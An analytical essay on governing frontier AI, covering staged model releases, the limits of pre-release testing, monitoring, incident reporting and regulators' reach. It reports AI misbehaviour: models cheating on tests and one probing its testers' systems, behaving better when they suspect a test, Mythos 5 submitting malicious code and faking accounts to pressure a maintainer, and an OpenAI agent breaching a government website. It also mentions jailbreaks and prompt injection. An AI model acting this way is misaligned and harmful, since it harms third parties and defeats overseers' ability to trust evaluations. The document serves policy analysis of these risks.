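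No sanction available to an AI industry body is nearly as severe as a nuclear operator's loss of insurance. A mutual insurer owned by the developers could provide a comparable sanction, but it is only a proposal. The founders of SAFA, the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have not announced any penalties. As a backstop, the federal government can impose export controls overnight, but developers hold no licence that it could revoke, and it has no settled arrangement for receiving warnings from an industry body. INPO, by contrast, could report the Peach Bottom plant to an agency with clear authority to close it.

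Foreign developers and companies that publish their weights might not join an industry body. If its rules delay members' models or make them more expensive, some customers will move to a developer that follows none of them. The nuclear industry offers a partial precedent for oversight across borders. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organises peer reviews much like INPO's. It can bring experienced engineers into a foreign plant but cannot close one. Peer pressure can do even less about weights that a developer has already published.

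### Whether an accident would supply the motive

Some people expect a major AI accident to create the shared interest that AI developers now lack. Their best evidence is Three Mile Island, since nuclear utilities founded INPO within nine months of the accident and gave it an inspection process a few years later. Governments may also treat AI companies as a group. After the incidents of summer 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. If each developer expects to suffer for its rivals' mistakes, it has more reason to care how they behave.

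But accidents have produced weak oversight bodies at least as often as strong ones. The 1965 blackout led to voluntary rules, which became binding only after a second disaster and an act of Congress. Bhopal led to Responsible Care, which had no effective sanctions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the commission that investigated it recommended a safety institute independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that organisation. An accident can persuade competitors to create a shared oversight body, but they still decide how much power to give it unless a government does.

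The accident would also have to frighten people without doing too much harm. Three Mile Island terrified the public but caused no deaths that researchers could clearly attribute to it, so the industry could learn from it with unusually little harm to people. The Hugging Face break-in was also a warning that did fairly little harm. So far it has been followed by an accord without penalties and a planned standards body without a government supervisor, which looks more like the chemical industry in 1989 than nuclear power in 1979.

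## Whether testing can decide when a model moves to the next stage

An industry body, a licensed verifier or a government agency with the power to hold back a model has to decide when to allow its release. Every proposal that sets conditions on release uses tests to inform that decision. The usual precedent is the drug trial, in which a new medicine reaches more people only as evidence about it builds up.

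### What drug trials measure

Before the first trial in people, a company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and study plan. The agency has 30 days to review them and can put the trial on hold. The table shows the phases that follow, as FDA's *Step 3* describes them.

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much of the drug can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
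| 2 | Are there signs that it works, and what other side effects appear? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it benefit a specific group of patients? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | About 25–30% |
| 4, after approval | What happens in wider use? | Several thousand | Varies | Already on sale |

Of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 70 go on to Phase 2 and 23 to Phase 3, and only six or seven get past Phase 3. Roughly two-thirds of the drugs that fail have already passed at least one phase, so a good early result is weak evidence that a drug will succeed.

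Even a large drug trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case, whereas a million patients would include about 100. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people took it. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

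Drug trial results are informative because the drug stays the same from one phase to the next, the company tests it for a defined use, and doctors can measure the outcome. A frontier model changes much more between tests. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that differed substantially in its abilities from the final version. A general-purpose model also has no defined use, and releasing it to the public allows thousands of uses at once.

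Outcomes are easier to measure in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, testers can see whether a simulated attack succeeded, which is about as clear a measure as a blood test. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI agent would stay within its limits if left unsupervised for a week. Some AI models also behave differently in tests than in actual use, whereas a drug works the same way inside and outside a trial.

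### How Anthropic released Mythos

The best-documented staged release of a frontier model began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Attackers could have used the same ability, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards to reliably stop them.

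Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to hold the model back. The decision was cautious, but the company based it on a judgement that went beyond the framework's thresholds and tests.

Anthropic instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

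The project also showed that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that the model had reported in open-source software, and about 91% were real. But the software's maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and some asked the company to slow down. These figures were early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Even so, releasing the model in stages had the advantage of revealing a shortage of people to write repairs, which no test of the model alone could have done.

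Access then widened, stopped and widened again.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more can join, from more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; existing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after the US government imposes export controls |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations |
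| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for three tiers of access to Anthropic's most capable models |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology or chemistry, and a less capable model answers them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The decision to release Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on how well the classifiers worked. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for all kinds of requests. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

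A week before the launch, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. It may have finished them during that week. But its earlier announcements about the project had not specified what test result would be good enough, so outsiders could not check whether the safeguards had met a standard set in advance.

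The government soon disagreed about how safe the release was. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, the method gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to compare the new model with what attackers could already use.

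Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

Developers and the government still had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Agreeing on this system before the next dispute would be more useful than adding a few days to the review.

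Anthropic continued to widen access to the less restricted models, but only for organisations it had vetted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version is still available only to vetted organisations. General release therefore now means that everyone gets a restricted version, while the developer decides who can use the full one.

### Why operators of critical infrastructure go first

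A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time to use what it finds. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a power company has to wait for a repair, check that it won't disrupt anything, and install it on every affected machine. Anthropic found that serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks on average to repair, not counting the time users needed to install the new version. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers could exploit many of the flaws before defenders fixed them.

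This is why Anthropic's June expansion brought in organisations from power, water, healthcare and communications. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The June 2026 executive order also provides for trusted partners to get early access. When Mythos 5 returned later that month, it went first to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

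Whoever chooses the partners for early access gains a great deal of influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A small hospital may need the help more than a large bank, but it probably has nobody who could check the model's findings. Organisations with access also become attractive targets, and Justin Beals, the head of a security start-up, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that they need continuous checks.

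Anthropic chose the partners because it trusted them, so a month without incidents is very weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same model. Early access reveals more about the model's own faults, because an agent can misbehave even when its customer is careful. The head start is also temporary. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

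### What a good test result leaves open

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks, so completing them no longer shows how much more capable a later model is.

Testers can write harder tests, but models have been catching up within months. Frontier models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

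OpenAI's model got that score with a setup adapted for the company's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%. If a law had placed special duties on any model scoring above 80%, the choice of setup would have decided whether those duties applied. A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model can be should test it with the setup that brings out its strongest performance, and developers are usually the ones who know how to build that setup.

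Reviewers also have little time. The June order allows up to 30 days, and METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. The FDA takes 30 days just to decide whether the first human trial may begin. A review as long as a drug trial would make little sense for a model that its developer may replace within months, but a short one can easily miss rare faults.

Anthropic, for example, searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access and found three cases in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of catching at least one such case.

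Cheating can distort capability scores too. UK AISI has caught models cheating and treats its count of detected cases as a minimum. In one cyber test, which was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

### Models that suspect a test

Many newer models can tell that someone may be testing them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

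That figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, since a model could suspect a test and carry on as usual. If it had the same suspicion in ordinary use, the test could still be a fair guide to its behaviour. The results would be misleading if the model could tell tests from real work and behaved better when it recognised a test.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect.

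A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did find that a model cheated less when told it was being tested. The task tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, and Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice describes it as tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, a tester who makes the purpose of a test obvious could see only about a fifth of the cheating that users would experience.

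Making tests more realistic should help, but UK AISI has found this difficult. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. In a later round of this work, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted. But when asked, every model could reliably tell the simulations from records of real use, so UK AISI could not rule out that they had behaved well because they recognised a test.

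Mythos 5 shows how a reassuring test result can mislead. Before the model's release in June, Anthropic's automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour. In July, UK AISI discovered that the model had gone beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test with internet access. It took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

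Nobody suffered real-world harm. The testers had also switched off the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5, so the result is weak evidence about the public version. But it shows that Mythos 5 could behave much worse in one setting than its overall assessment suggested. Testing can give strong evidence of a problem but weaker evidence that there is none, because the testers may not have created the conditions in which the problem appears.

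### Risky use before release

A check made only at release misses the period of internal use. Before allowing Mythos Preview into its internal agent tools, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour test period in which specialists ran about 12 kinds of assessment and found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing its own goals. But the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when Anthropic monitored the model's internal use, according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's safety report.

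An earlier check is still worth having, because a model that failed it would never reach those tools. But 24 hours is very little time. In drug development, Phase 1 volunteers know they are taking part in a trial, and doctors watch them closely. A company ought to treat its internal use of a new model as a trial too, limiting what the model can reach and recording what it does.

Testing can also do harm before internal use officially begins. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real organisation's systems during a cyber test built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic did not find the incident until August. A rule that applies only from release, or even from internal deployment, would have taken effect too late to prevent it.

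### Weights that nobody can recall

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. To limit misuse, the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The reduced score was still far above the 33% scored by the model's predecessor.

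If a researcher finds a serious new danger in Moonshot's model after people have downloaded it, Moonshot cannot fix their copies, whereas Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 for every user at once. Someone who has a copy can also often train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, with only a little extra training.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with the weights. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained without certain biological material resisted extensive attempts to train it back in, although they could still use such material if it was in the prompt. Hacking skill is probably harder to remove this way because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. That would help explain why Kimi's score fell by less than ten percentage points.

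Before publishing a model's weights, developers should therefore test how dangerous a hostile user could make the model through further training. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. This is a much better test for open weights than asking the finished model dangerous questions, though it can't account for better training methods invented later.

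### What can make up for a weak test

Stricter tests are worthwhile before a model is used internally and before its weights are published. For hosted models, overseers can also rely on what happens after each move to a new stage, which gives them evidence that no short test can provide.

Continuous monitoring is the most direct way to get that evidence. Often, one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning and blocks anything dangerous. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring real work may reveal a model that behaves well only in tests.

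Monitoring can cover far more cases than a test. After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The company found no others as serious as the four incidents it knew about. However, this search came months after the January incident, and the company relied on its own model to judge the behaviour of its other models.

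Monitoring may also become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. For instance, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is of little use if that reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing. Oversight that depends on monitoring therefore needs regular tests of whether the monitors catch staged misbehaviour.

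Incident reporting lets other companies and governments learn from a failure that monitoring has found. UK AISI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of the Mythos 5 incident, which should help other testers avoid the same mistake. But a legal reporting deadline helps only after someone notices the incident, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident.

Acting on these findings requires the authority to withdraw access. The June episode showed how quickly access to a hosted model can be withdrawn. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality, which might have let Anthropic keep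 the models running for Americans.

With tiers of verified users, an authority could respond more narrowly by suspending the least restricted tier and leaving the public version running, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. The authority would need published criteria to do this fairly. Anthropic objected to the June order but said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

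Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A bad result should therefore be enough to stop a model, but a model with good results should move forward only if the developer can also show a good record from the present stage, with monitoring that would probably have caught serious faults. Publishing weights calls for the longest record, because the developer has to build all of it before publication. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after releasing the model.

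## Whether sector regulators can reach the model itself

To judge whether a frontier model is ready for its next stage, a regulator needs access to the model and to its developer's monitoring. Sector regulators usually have neither. A medicines authority, for example, sees a finished product whose maker may rent the model from one company through another company's cloud service. How much this lack of access matters depends on where the harm falls.

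### Three kinds of harm

When harm stays within one sector, existing law can often deal with it without anyone examining the software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The tribunal only had to decide what the airline's website had told him.

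A second kind of harm comes from a fault in a model that many sectors use. OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, sometimes writes down sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that this happened in about 1% of the recordings tested, and that 38% of the invented passages were harmful in some way. The Associated Press reported the same year that about 30,000 clinicians used a medical note-taking tool built on Whisper. The tool deleted the original recordings, so nobody could check the notes against them. A health regulator could act against that tool, but not against subtitling or call-centre software with the same fault. OpenAI had also published Whisper's weights, so a corrected version would not replace the copies already in use.

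In ordinary software, the maintainers have to repair a fault that many users share. In October 2026, researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Several Australian government sites went offline for urgent repairs (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Broadcasters, charities and government departments all needed the same fix, and PHP's maintainers supplied it.

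The third kind belongs to no sector. An AI agent may go beyond its task and harm someone who never bought it, used it or agreed to its use, as happened in Australia in June 2026.

### How an agent breached the Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file.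 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

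| Interval | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring of agents |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | An official contact point, and rules on who must pass on a warning |

If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of recording it internally, Australia would have known by mid-August, still about eight weeks after the breach. A reporting deadline would have removed only the delay between OpenAI recording the breach and reporting it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and now thought it better to share partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over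 rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The company's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

### An incident outside every regulator's field

Services Australia could repair its website, but it has no authority over AI companies. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security and electronic intelligence, investigated the intrusion, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). The privacy regulator's powers mostly concern personal information, and the agent apparently took none. A health regulator would have had no product to inspect. OpenAI was running the agent in its own training and evaluation,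 as the company acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so no Australian hospital or insurer had chosen to use it.

Criminal law was also a poor fit. Australia's basic hacking offence requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised, which is difficult to prove if no employee chose the target. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) said in November that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties.

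The government had ordered a review in September, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing offences, penalties and reporting duties were adequate. PM&C's report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own arrangements. Officials had good procedures for malicious attacks, but these were not designed to identify an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

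This experience seems to have changed the government's position. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. It could penalise frontier developers that break mandatory security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Companies would also have to manage serious risks and keep publishing information about their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

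The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the harm. Another recommendation is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. These two recommendations could conflict, since a company that fears prosecution has a reason to disclose less.

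Much of this remains undecided. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 but has not announced the size of the penalties. Bot Mutiny notes that Albanese did not directly say whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models. Australia's main leverage is access to its market, which would matter little to a developer with no Australian business.

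### Supervising the suppliers that banks share

Financial regulators have gone furthest in following risks from the companies they license to those companies' suppliers. Many banks rent computing from the same few cloud providers, so one failure can stop several banks at once. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted Lloyds and other British banks. No single bank can inspect such a supplier thoroughly or make it change much, but an authority acting for all of them might be able to.

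Britain created its critical third parties regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply the same month. Both let financial authorities supervise a technology company directly, even though it is not a bank.

| | UK: critical third parties regime | EU: DORA |
|---|---|---|
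| Who designates a supplier | The Treasury, after consulting the financial regulators | The three European financial supervisory authorities |
| Main test | Whether its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it | How much harm its failure would do, how heavily important firms rely on it, and how hard it is to replace |
| Information | Regulators can demand documents, require incident reports and commission expert reviews | An overseer can demand documents and inspect premises |
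| Power to require changes | Binding rules and directions | Recommendations; the supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them |
| Strongest measures | Restricting or banning its services to financial firms | Daily penalties for refusing information or inspection; national authorities can make banks suspend or end their contracts |

Under DORA, a supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If it cooperates with the inspection but rejects the resulting recommendation, the authorities have to put pressure on its customers instead.

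The European authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, with 19 companies on it, in November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. In Britain, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies that finance depends on. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, so supervisors already have a way to reach two developers. Banks can get other developers' models through the big cloud services, so a supervisor could start by asking the cloud company about those models.

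Designating a developer could help with shared faults. Under the British rules, a designated supplier must manage changes to its services, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents. A regulator might therefore ask a developer how it checks a new version before banks receive it, and how quickly it could restore the old one. The answers would also be useful to hospitals, if the financial regulator could share them.

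But the approach has serious limits for frontier AI. It mainly protects the services that banks receive. If a model works for every bank but helps a criminal design a weapon, the banks have no disruption to report. The approach would not have covered the Medicare breach either, because no bank was using the agent. Supervision also begins only after many firms depend on a supplier. The European authorities collected banks' records of their suppliers in spring 2025 and published the list in November, by which time a developer may have replaced its leading model. Threatening to stop banks from buying a model also puts much less pressure on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

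### What regulators did about hacking ability

These limits mattered in 2026, when frontier models became very good at finding software flaws. In April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger. Financial authorities could press banks to strengthen their defences, but they did not control who got the model. When the US government held back Anthropic's models in June, it used the Commerce Department's export controls.

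Australia's advice to its own agencies was also defensive. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warned of a "vulnerability storm", because frontier AI makes known flaws and outdated systems more dangerous. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the government told agencies they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. This is sensible for an organisation that cannot influence what developers release. But if thousands of organisations each have to repair their systems because of one new model, asking its developer to delay release or restrict access may be much cheaper.

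### Ways of dividing the work

Regulators do not have to choose between examining models and supervising their uses, but governments have to decide which institution does each and how the institutions share what they learn.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A central body tests models and passes its findings to sector regulators | One skilled team can find a fault before every sector meets it | Sector regulators may not receive, understand or act on the findings |
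| Sector regulators set conditions for use and report incidents to a central body | People who know hospitals or banks judge the harm there | The central body learns of many faults only after someone gets hurt |
| One agency does both | No handover between agencies | It needs expertise in every sector, and its mistakes affect them all |

The first two arrangements can work together, and probably should. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain could do the central testing, but a developer could still withhold the model that most needs examining. In Australia, a regulator that can impose penalties would back the testers.

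Consider how a fault might travel through the first arrangement. Suppose a central team finds that a model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents it has been asked to summarise. A fraudster could use this to change a loan application, and a careless supplier's template might alter a patient's record. The warning then has to pass through five steps:

1. The team reports the fault to the developer and records which version has it. *Possible loss:* the developer has since changed the model, or its agreement with the testers keeps the finding confidential.
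2. The team warns the regulators of banking, health and other sectors. *Possible loss:* part of the finding is classified, or the team reports a benchmark score that means nothing to a specialist in medical devices.
3. Each regulator works out which companies use the model. *Possible loss:* a hospital bought a record-keeping program and doesn't know whose model is inside it.
4. Those companies check their products and install a fix. *Possible loss:* a software supplier wrongly assumes that the developer's update has solved the problem.
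5. The regulators tell the central team about any further incidents. *Possible loss:* staff record them as clerical errors.

If each step independently worked 90% of the time, the chain would work only about 59% of the time. The last step matters especially for rare faults. If the model caused 12 incidents in a year, spread evenly over six sectors, each regulator would see two and might reasonably treat them as isolated mistakes. A team that saw all 12 would be much more likely to recognise the cause.

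The Medicare case suggests such losses could realistically happen. OpenAI's warning took nine days to get from one government agency to others in the same country, even though the company had described the flaw in plain English. PM&C recommended stronger information sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

Governments can make some handovers of information compulsory. Financial firms in the EU already have to keep registers of their technology contracts, which would help with the third step if they named the models inside the products. The AI Act also provides for information to pass in the other direction. A national authority that is investigating a high-risk AI system and cannot get enough information about the underlying model can ask the EU's AI Office, which must send whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. There has been little chance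 to test this process because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order airlines to change anything. When the board recommends something to the Department of Transportation, the law gives the department 90 days to say whether it will follow the recommendation. A central AI tester could have the same right to a written answer from sector regulators, who could reject its warning but would have to explain why.

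A single agency would avoid these exchanges between institutions, though its own departments might communicate no better. It would also have to learn how doctors prescribe and how banks lend. A sector regulator that lost its authority over AI might no longer see how a hospital or bank works as a whole, where the same mistake can involve both a person and a machine.

### The case against a central body

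Some opponents of a new AI authority think it would mostly duplicate existing law. Fraud, negligence and discrimination are unlawful in every sector, whatever tools people use. Some general authorities can already investigate developers directly, as the Federal Trade Commission is doing with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company whose AI agent leaked bank customers' data might already have to report the leak to a bank supervisor, a privacy regulator and a cyber security agency. Adding an AI regulator would mean another form, another deadline and possibly conflicting instructions. Two agencies might also each assume the other was handling the problem.

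The Medicare breach is also a good argument for this side. Kwon told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and a human intruder could presumably have used the same flaw. Fixing the flaw would have protected the website from both human and AI intruders, without anyone having to define or test a frontier model.

But better website security would not have made OpenAI notice its agent sooner or tell the government in August. It would also have protected only that website, while the company's agents were getting into others. The objection is therefore strong against a central body that writes its own rules for hospitals and banks, but much weaker against one that deals only with developers. Most of the duties Australia proposes fall on developers, so they should overlap little with sector rules. They could still overlap with cyber security law, because both may require a company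 to report the same intrusion. The government could remove much of that burden by accepting one report and sending it to every agency that needs it.
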